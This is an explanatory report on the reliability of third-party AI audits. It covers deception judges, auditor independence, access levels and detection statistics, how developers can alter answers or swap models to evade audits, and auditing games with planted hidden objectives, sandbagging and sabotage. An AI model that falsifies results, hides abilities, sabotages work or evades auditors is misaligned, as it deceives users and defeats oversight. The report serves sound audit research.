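# How reliable are third-party audits of AI system behaviour, including blinded review?

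## What an AI behaviour audit is and how its reliability is measured

An AI behaviour audit is a structured check of what an AI system does, or of what its developer claims about it, against a stated question or standard. Auditors query the system, read records of its past work, or review the developer's evidence. A third-party audit is one done by an auditor that neither built nor sells the system. Demand for these audits has grown quickly. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). How useful such a pledge is depends on how reliable the auditors' verdicts are, and auditors can make errors at several points between reading the record and reaching a conclusion.

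### From record to verdict

An auditor may have to decide whether an AI agent deceived its user. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task on its own, calling tools such as a code editor or a calendar. For example, a user might ask an agent to repair a program, and the agent might report that every test passes. The auditor works from the transcript of the run, which records the user's instructions, each tool call with its result, and each message the agent wrote.

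The auditor compares the agent's report with the record of what the agent did. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents under pressure, uses an AI judge, which is a model that classifies another model's transcripts. The judge extracts the agent's claims and observations, links each to its source, and then decides whether the agent was deceptive. If the test log shows three failures and the agent claims that every test passes, the verdict is falsification. If the agent instead reports that three tests still fail, the verdict is "not deceptive", even though the program is still broken. A reply such as "the main fixes are in place" is harder to classify. *AgentDecept* counts it as equivocation if the agent had already seen the failures and used wording that plays them down.

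A false statement can be an honest mistake, so the auditor has to establish what information the agent had received. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that handle staffing over the workplace chat tool Slack, the first judge may call a claim false only if it conflicts with material the agent had seen before writing the message. The judge has to quote the message exactly and identify the earlier item that conflicts with it. A second judge then reads the agent's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, for signs that the agent had recognised the claim as false or unverifiable before sending it. *DecepEval* (2026) excludes that step and forbids its judge from inferring hidden reasoning. Its judge labels an answer deceptive if the contrary fact reached the agent and the final answer states the opposite on an important point. If an agent read a test log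 showing failures, wrote nothing about it in its reasoning and then reported success, it would count as deceptive under the *DecepEval* rule but remain unconfirmed at *Trilemma*'s second stage, even if both judges read the evidence correctly.

Some errors are simpler, such as confusing who said what. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies an AI judge to customer-support conversations, in which customers sometimes repeat false claims supposedly made by an earlier representative. The judge's instructions include a long warning, partly in capitals, against attributing those claims to the agent.

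### Who does the auditing

In a developer-run audit, the company that built the system designs, runs and reports the test. It has the best access to the system and the strongest incentive to find a favourable result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

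Hiring a firm removes only part of that problem. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic funds the work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to business customers, which NPR describes as a potential conflict of interest.

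METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its use of computing power it does not fully pay for give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. AFP reports that critics also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

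Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not depend on clients for business. According to Brundage and colleagues, their tests before release have found problems that developers then fixed. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, is working on shared methods. But all outside testers still rely largely on the developer's consent. NPR reported that, as of September 2026, no law required third-party evaluation and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it.

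In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) class an auditor as external only if it has no contractual tie to the audited company. An outside firm such as Accenture is therefore an internal auditor by their definition, and a contracted auditor is internal even when the law requires the audit. They also observe that external auditors struggle to get the information a thorough audit needs, so more independent auditors tend to have less access.

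### What the auditor can see

An auditor who sees only the program-repairing agent's outputs reads "every test passes" and can give the system new tasks to see whether it makes similar claims. A transcript adds the test log, which the auditor can use to show that the claim is false. Written reasoning may show that the agent had noticed the failures, although a model's reasoning text does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. Model internals let the auditor examine the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the network computes as it runs). Company documents and staff can provide other evidence, such as how the developer trained the system and what its own tests found. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees.

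Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor's type of access determines what an audit can conclude. They define black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the internals and lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, to bring out dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests.

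Their central argument is that a query that elicits a failure shows that the failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of clean answers shows that it is absent. They illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. Black-box testers can only collect examples in which the model did not pander. An auditor with white-box access could train a classifier on the model's internal activity. If the classifier could not tell whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are still imperfect, so white-box access makes the stronger conclusion possible but does not guarantee it.

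*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. According to the paper, this access gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any model design and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open which contexts require more. That seems fair, but its claim that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong. A developer can change filters, tools or standing instructions after the audit without changing the model, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

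Outside evaluators have had less access than these proposals call for. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, written reasoning or model internals. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by October Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, but no access to model architecture.

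### AI Assurance Levels

Since "audited" can mean anything from a few weeks of queries to years of inspection, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | Should detect | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
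| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, written reasoning, some non-public information about one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
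| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentation | Extremely sophisticated deception, for example through compromised monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

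The important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At those levels, a developer that removed the worst transcripts before handing over a sample might well escape notice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable, at a roughly estimated $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year at $1 million or more. They expected AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are mostly hypothetical for now, in 2027 at the earliest, given heavy investment, and at a cost of several million dollars a year.

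Several of these writers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems. The writers give no error rates for their audit levels. An AAL-2 audit should catch cherry-picked results, but how often it does would have to be measured.

### Measuring whether the verdicts are right

Sensitivity is the share of faults that an audit finds. The false positive rate is the share of faultless records that it flags. How far to trust a particular flag depends on both rates and on how common faults are.

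If 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a deception, an audit with a sensitivity of 90% finds 9 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,990. About 109 transcripts are then flagged, and roughly one flag in twelve is correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 19 flags, nearly half of them correct.

Some faults occur more often than this in ordinary use, though they are still uncommon. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research nonprofit Transluce used AI judges to review 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. Severe cases of "overselling success", such as declaring an unfinished task done, appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset. If that were the true rate, the hypothetical audit above would flag about 260 of 10,000 transcripts, and 62% of the flags would be correct. Small error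 rates also affect the reported rate of overselling, because a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would report it in 1% of sessions even if no agent had oversold anything.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it can be checked by reviewing the flags. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that a check of 104 transcripts found 23% of the flags for false claims to be wrong, so the researchers applied corrections across their whole dataset. Sensitivity, the share of faults that are flagged, is harder to measure because it requires knowing which faults were missed, which means labelling a full sample by hand or planting faults on purpose. For the monitor that OpenAI ran over GPT-5's written reasoning in 2025, the think tank AEI gives a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. That precision would not hold in a collection where deception was much rarer.

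Often nobody has the true answers, and researchers ask instead whether reviewers agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one verdict dominates, since two people who say "fine" to nearly everything will match most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement for two reviewers, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of records on which the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

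Correcting for chance agreement can greatly lower the score. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators graded agents' false claims of completion as "hard" if there was a concrete defect behind the claim and "soft" if not. They agreed on 36 of 40 claims from one model, so pₒ was 0.90. But 38 of the 40 claims were hard, which put chance agreement at 0.86 and kappa at 0.04 / 0.14, or 0.29. On another sample, annotators judged whether the agent had claimed success at all, and agreement in 48 of 50 cases gave a kappa of 0.85. The paper argues that 0.29 understates the agreement and offers an adjusted value of 0.80. That value reasonably describes these 40 cases, but two examples are too few for any statistic to establish whether the annotators can recognise soft claims.

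Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Disagreement on a yes-or-no question shows that one reviewer has made a mistake, but a mistake they share goes unnoticed. Two reviewers who cleared all 10,000 transcripts in the example would agree every time and miss all ten deceptions. Tests that compare AI judges with human labels have the same limitation. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 model responses and initially agreed on 92% of one half and 90% of the other. A third settled the disputes, and the best AI judge then matched the final labels 94% of the time. If the researchers shared a mistake, a judge that repeated it would score higher than one that didn't.

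Shared mistakes can come from a test that measures the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which an audit measures what it claims to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the AI developers' industry body, gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge, which might measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a biological weapon. Likewise, a judge that labels every false statement as deception may be perfectly consistent but measure how often agents make errors rather than how often they deceive.

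Reviewers may also share a prejudice. Blinding means withholding information that could sway the verdict, such as which model or company produced a transcript, so that reviewers rely on the evidence rather than their opinion of the company. For instance, the AI judges in *SWE-DeceptionBench* received the user's request, the model's complete output and the labelling criteria, but not the model's name.

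## What an audit can detect in principle

### Rare behaviour

Suppose that an agent misbehaves in a share p of its runs and that an auditor examines n independent runs. All of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who examines 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 runs. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave about 100 times a day.

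An auditor who finds nothing can still put an upper limit on the rate. If p were 3/n, the chance of n clean runs would be about 5%, so after n clean runs the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 runs that limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the example. As Casper and colleagues point out, clean answers never prove absence, but they do lower the limit. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many runs.

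Both formulas hold only if the auditor recognises every bad run. If the auditor catches only half of them (a sensitivity of 50%), the upper limit on the rate of bad runs after 1,000 clean verdicts doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

A more serious problem arises if the audited runs differ from real use. Suppose an agent deletes files only in long sessions on large codebases, and the auditor sets it short tasks. The auditor will see no deletions, however many short tasks the agent runs. The same happens if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The 3/n ceiling still holds for the kind of run audited, but it gives no information about the rate among customers. Repeating tasks causes a milder version of the problem, because 100 repeats of each of ten tasks cover far fewer situations than 1,000 different tasks.

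### Altered answers

The formulas also assume that the developer passes on the system's actual outputs. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The paper was partly a response to a press report that Meta had deleted the scam advertisements that Japanese regulators would have found in their own searches.

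The model is a fairness audit of a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor submits a set of cases, calculates the approval rate for each of two groups, and passes the system if the rates differ by no more than a set tolerance. The developer can see which cases belong to the audit and may change any of the answers before returning them. Customers still receive the system's unaltered decisions.

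A developer needs to change very few answers to hide a gap in approval rates between two groups. In a group of 200 people, one changed answer moves the approval rate by half a percentage point. Hiding a gap that exceeds the tolerance by g takes at least g × n_min changes, where n_min is the number of cases in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between the groups, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two changes. If the smaller group has only 40 cases, one change is enough.

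The auditor can respond with check queries, which are cases whose proper answers the auditor already knows. People can label these cases in advance, or the auditor can put them to the public service while posing as an ordinary customer. If the developer changes m of n answers and k of the queries are checks, the auditor catches at least one change with a probability of about

1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the developer cannot tell a check query from any other. Suppose the developer alters 50 of 1,000 answers and the auditor has placed 20 check queries at random. If the developer cannot recognise any of the checks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With q at 0.8, the value in the paper's illustration, the chance drops to 56%.

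If a developer changes two answers in 400, 20 check queries have only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the changes. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 310 checks, and an auditor who already had trustworthy answers to 310 of the 400 cases would have little need for the developer's answers. Check queries therefore work well when a developer has to change many answers to pass, but not when it would have failed narrowly.

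The same arithmetic could apply to transcripts. An auditor could run 20 tasks through ordinary customer accounts, record each run, and later compare those records with the developer's logs. This would work only if the developer could not identify the auditor's accounts.

Godinot and colleagues add a protocol that hides which answers the auditor will look at. The two sides agree on a large candidate set of cases. The developer answers all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later. The auditor then fetches the answers to a random subset by private information retrieval, which lets someone look up database entries without the owner learning which ones. To be confident of passing, the developer has to alter answers throughout the candidate set and overcorrect, because a random subset may show a larger gap than the whole set.

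The researchers calculated the protocol's effect on three datasets for a developer that wants to hide half of its unfairness. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the number of altered answers needed to hide a racial gap rose from 39 to 156. With 20 check queries, the chance of detection rose from 37% to 60%. The protocol helped much less on a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up about 8% of the cases. Even with 50 check queries, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

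The fourfold rise in altered answers overstates the gain in detection, which depends on the share of answers altered. That share only doubled, since the candidate sets were twice as large as the audit sets. It doubled because the calculation assumes that the developer erases the whole gap in the candidate set but only half of it in the ordinary audit. A developer that accepted a higher risk of failing could change fewer answers. The protocol also depends on a candidate set that resembles real use. Since the developer knows every case in the set, it can treat those cases fairly and other cases unfairly.

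### Private knowledge

When a system's answer to a check query differs from the label people gave that query, the developer may have tampered with the answer or the system may have made a mistake. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines how much unfairness a developer can hide without producing more mismatches than honest mistakes would explain.

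Their auditor has a prior, the set of systems one could reasonably expect to meet given what the auditor knows about the task. To pass, a system must give fair answers and belong to this set. A developer that knows the set can always choose answers that meet both conditions, if any exist, so a prior built on a public benchmark offers no protection. The researchers propose that the auditor keep a private collection of labelled cases and suspect manipulation if the system's error rate on them is above a threshold.

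The method works better if the labels themselves show a gap between the groups. A dishonest developer changes its answers just enough to make them fair. If the labels are unequal, this moves the answers away from the labels and raises the error rate. But if the labels are perfectly fair, it moves the answers closer to them, and the auditor cannot detect the change.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits with US census records on employment and with photographs of celebrities. The simulated developers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the best system they could train and increased the number of labelled cases from 100 to 5,000. The difference a developer could hide shrank to zero in only one of four settings, where the task was to tell whether the person in a photograph was smiling.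 Because that task is easy, honest developers' systems make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three, some unfairness stayed hidden however many cases the auditor had. Deciding whether an agent's report plays down a failure is probably closer to these harder tasks.

### Selecting a model that passes

A developer may be able to get the result it wants without falsifying a single answer. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual cases. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, study developers who exploit this, for instance to justify refusing a particular loan applicant. In what they call hard manipulation, the developer edits the parameters of a finished model. In soft manipulation, the developer trains many models by ordinary methods and submits the most convenient one. Their table sets out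 what an auditor could identify at each level of disclosure:

| The auditor receives | Hard manipulation (edited parameters) | Soft manipulation (selected model) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the chance to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Identified | Passes |
| Also a plan registered before the search | Identified | Identified |

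Querying a model exposes neither editing nor selection, because the manipulated model answers consistently. An auditor with the training data and code can reach the original, unedited model. This does not reveal selection, because the disclosed code does produce the submitted model. To catch selection, the auditor needs a plan that the developer committed to beforehand. These conclusions come from reasoning about each case, and they assume that developers may give vague descriptions but will not fabricate documents, because they fear the penalties.

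The researchers tested how far each manipulation can go, using four standard datasets on credit, income and rearrest. Editing parameters let them reverse the decision for all but one of the people they considered, while keeping the model's error score within 1% of the best model's. Selection affected fewer people, and at the same tolerance, between 5% and 49% of individuals, depending on the dataset, had at least one acceptable model that reversed their decision. Requiring good results on four further measures lowered this range to between 3% and 35%. Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in fields such as insurance, hiring and banking. Every field required some documentation of the model, but none required developers to register a plan in advance.

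Selection can also undermine the 3/n ceiling. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, each of which deceives users in 3% of runs, and tests each version 100 times. The chance that a given version shows no deception is about 5%, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. An auditor who saw only that version's record would wrongly put its rate below 3%. Fresh runs by the auditor would correct the error, because that version deceives users as often as the others.

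### What deeper access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor spot a false answer. They trained 1,500 small classifiers on synthetic data. To imitate a dishonest developer, they replaced a model's response to one input with its response to a nearby input. They chose one for which the model gave the opposite decision with similar confidence, so that the false response would not look odd. They then tested whether a small neural network, called a probe, could distinguish the false responses from the honest ones.

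The probe's score is the chance that it rated a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With access only to the yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score as well raised the average by 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. With every layer visible, the average was about 0.7. More than roughly 100 queries per model brought little further gain.

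The probe failed on predictions alone because it had no independent information about what each model should have answered, which check queries provide. By contrast, when Goyal and colleagues had probes estimate a fairness gap from honest answers, extra queries helped and internal access added little. More runs reduce sampling error, but an auditor who suspects dishonesty gains more from independent answers or deeper access.

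These classifiers are tiny compared with a language model, and the simulated developer was only partly dishonest, since it handed over the real internal activity for the substituted input. A developer that also fabricated the internal activity would presumably be harder to catch.

### Checking which model is answering

An audit is of little use to customers if they get a different model from the one the auditor examined. Many companies sell access to models that others built, and these companies can save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model.

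Auditing is difficult because honest providers also change a model's output. They choose how much randomness to allow, penalise repetition and insert hidden instructions, usually without documenting any of it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each returned answer with answers from a trusted copy of the model and checks whether its rank among them looks random. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set this test's threshold to tolerate honest variation and found that it then never detected a 10% substitution from 200 short answers.

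The paper's own test relies on the fact that legitimate settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable that model would find each returned text. The test then adjusts the temperature, which controls randomness, until the batch as a whole looks typical. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable, and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would explain.

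The false alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 services that the researchers had classed as honest. They then mixed in real answers from substitute models. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers substituted, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The table gives the test's detection rates for one claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary user settings with 200 requests.

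| Substitute | 5% of answers substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows a nearly complete failure, and doubling the number of requests did not help. The bottom two rows concern the same model, so the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the way a provider serves it.

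*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the tools they choose rather than the text they write. The auditor gives a model a simple task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several interchangeable tools for doing it. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so a model's choices over 20 tasks, each repeated 50 times, form a fingerprint that the auditor can compare with a trusted copy's. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models tested and never reported a difference when a model was compared with itself.

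In 15 trials in which only the hidden instructions changed, the tool test raised one false alarm (7%), the rank-based test eight (53%), and an older text comparison ten (67%). Fifteen trials are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large. The difference also casts some doubt on surveys that used text-based tests. One such survey flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, but some of those providers may only have added instructions.

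The tool test is much weaker against partial substitution. It failed to detect GPT-4o-mini passed off as GPT-4o once half of the requests went to the real model. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, sending 40% of requests to the real model was enough to avoid detection. Mei and colleagues' test can detect far smaller shares of substituted requests, but in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions. A flag from that test is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove substitution.

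A provider that recognises the test questions can also send only those questions to the real model. To counter this, Wang and colleagues propose keeping some questions private and replacing them often, much as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' auditor keeps the labelled cases private. In one trial, a substitute model trained to imitate the real model's choices passed on the questions it had trained on but failed on new ones.

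Both tests require a trusted copy of the claimed model. For a closed model, Wang and colleagues use the developer's official service as the reference. This comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but it cannot show whether the developer gives auditors one model and customers another.

### Shared blind spots

Even with an honest developer and the right model, reviewers make mistakes. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two miss different faults. If each misses a share p of the faults and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

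p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, both miss it with probability p² + rp(1 − p). The p² term is the probability that two independent reviewers would both miss it, and the second term comes from their tendency to miss the same faults. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 12% of faults, three times the 4% expected if they were independent.

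Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot solve this. They have in mind AI reviewers that share a model family, tools or safety filters with the system under audit. Their argument borrows a model of common failures from reliability engineering. A share γ of faults falls into a blind spot that all such reviewers have in common. Each reviewer misses any other fault independently, with probability u. The share of faults that escapes k reviewers is then

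γ + (1 − γ)·uᵏ

As k grows, the second term approaches zero and γ remains. In the example above, γ is 11.1% and u is 10%. A third reviewer of the same kind reduces the share of missed faults from 12% to 11.2%, and adding more can't reduce it below 11.1%. If the third reviewer were instead of a different kind, and also missed 20% of faults but independently of the others, the share would fall from 12% to 2.4%.

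A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for AI reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the correlation may differ in audits.

The existence of a hard floor is less certain than the correlation. The figures for pairs of reviewers fit the blind-spot model, but they also fit models in which faults range from easy to very hard and none is missed by every reviewer. In one standard model of this kind, a beta distribution of difficulty, single reviewers also miss 20% of faults and pairs miss 12%, but three reviewers would miss 8.8%, ten would miss 3.4%, and adding more would continue to help. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and treat their floor as an upper bound. To tell the two explanations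 apart, researchers would need at least three reviewers to judge the same faults. The paper's detection rates for different types of audit are also calculated from assumed values, so they are not evidence of how real audits perform.

Reviewers that share no components are not necessarily independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software experiment by Knight and Leveson, who studied 27 versions of a program that people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, which later theorists attributed to some inputs being hard for everyone.

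For the checks that matter most, Ghanem and Al-Bander favour a conventional program with fixed rules, alongside models from different vendors. A short script could check the program-repairing agent's report by counting the failures in the test log and comparing the totals. It would catch the false claim that every test passes, and it would not share a language model's blind spots, though a log cut off partway could mislead both the script and a model. The script would also miss the claim that "the main fixes are in place", since it can only check for what its author thought of.

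## Experiments in which auditors search for a planted fault

Researchers can measure an auditor's sensitivity by planting faults. In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and a blue team that doesn't know what the fault is investigates the model. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists breed for study. The red team knows what the fault is, so it can check the blue team's verdict. Researchers can also measure false alarms if they include models without faults.

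### The first game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, set the pattern for these experiments. They used synthetic documents to give a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. A model with this aim gives whatever answer it predicts will score well, even if another would serve the user better. They then trained the model to resist attempts to make it reveal the aim.

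*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. One way they did so, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), was to use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features a person can label, and look at which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the model may then reveal things it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

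Three of the four teams found the fault, which gives a sensitivity of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so this estimate covers only one fault. The game included no faultless models, so it could not measure the false-positive rate.

People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can, because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that replayed the game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When a further agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's internals and a search engine for its training data, which outside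 auditors rarely get. These rates may be somewhat high because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

### Adding faultless models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder auditing game, in which auditors had to distinguish models that performed below their real ability on tests from models that performed at it. A developer that misses such underperformance could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

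The red team prepared five models. Three were honest, and two underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was there. Some models, including honest ones, also had harmless oddities meant to confuse the investigators, a blue team of three or four people. The blue team received the models' weights, their test results and a weaker model known to be honest. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and examine internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. After each phase, it estimated the probability that each model was hiding an ability.

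| Model | Truth | Estimate before training access | Estimate after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would average two and a half. In each phase it caught one of the two underperformers, but not the same one. False alarms were the larger problem, because the team suspected all three honest models at first and still suspected two of them at the end. After the first phase, it declared Cedar, the underperformer it had missed, the only model fit to deploy.

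The blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompting. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, while the honest models' oddities looked like signs of concealment. A deception probe, which reads the model's internal activity, would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but it also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

Training helped more, and a single worked example from a test restored the full ability of both underperforming models. This is how the team caught Cedar. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the test where it underperformed. Later analysis suggests that this training would have corrected both verdicts. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such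 training to remove hidden underperformance, which is easier than diagnosing it. They decline to estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

Auditing worked far better in a game with less secretive models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. Two other models were benign. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to judge the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

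Without the researcher, the agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but their averages did not stand out because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved fairly often in milder ways. The researcher identified those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An audit can therefore find the evidence and still fail when someone condenses thousands of records into a verdict.

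The developer ran this audit, and the researcher who judged the models does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The high background level of misbehaviour made the task harder than it would be with Anthropic's released models, but the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. The game does not show how the same audit would perform against a model that sabotages subtly or recognises a test.

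### Benchmarks of automated auditors

*AuditBench* uses 56 doctored models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess by having it imitate replies that reveal nothing, and for some models they also penalised replies that reveal the behaviour.

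The investigator, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses. An AI judge counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate across all 56 models |
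|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, having it write the user's message, or having it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

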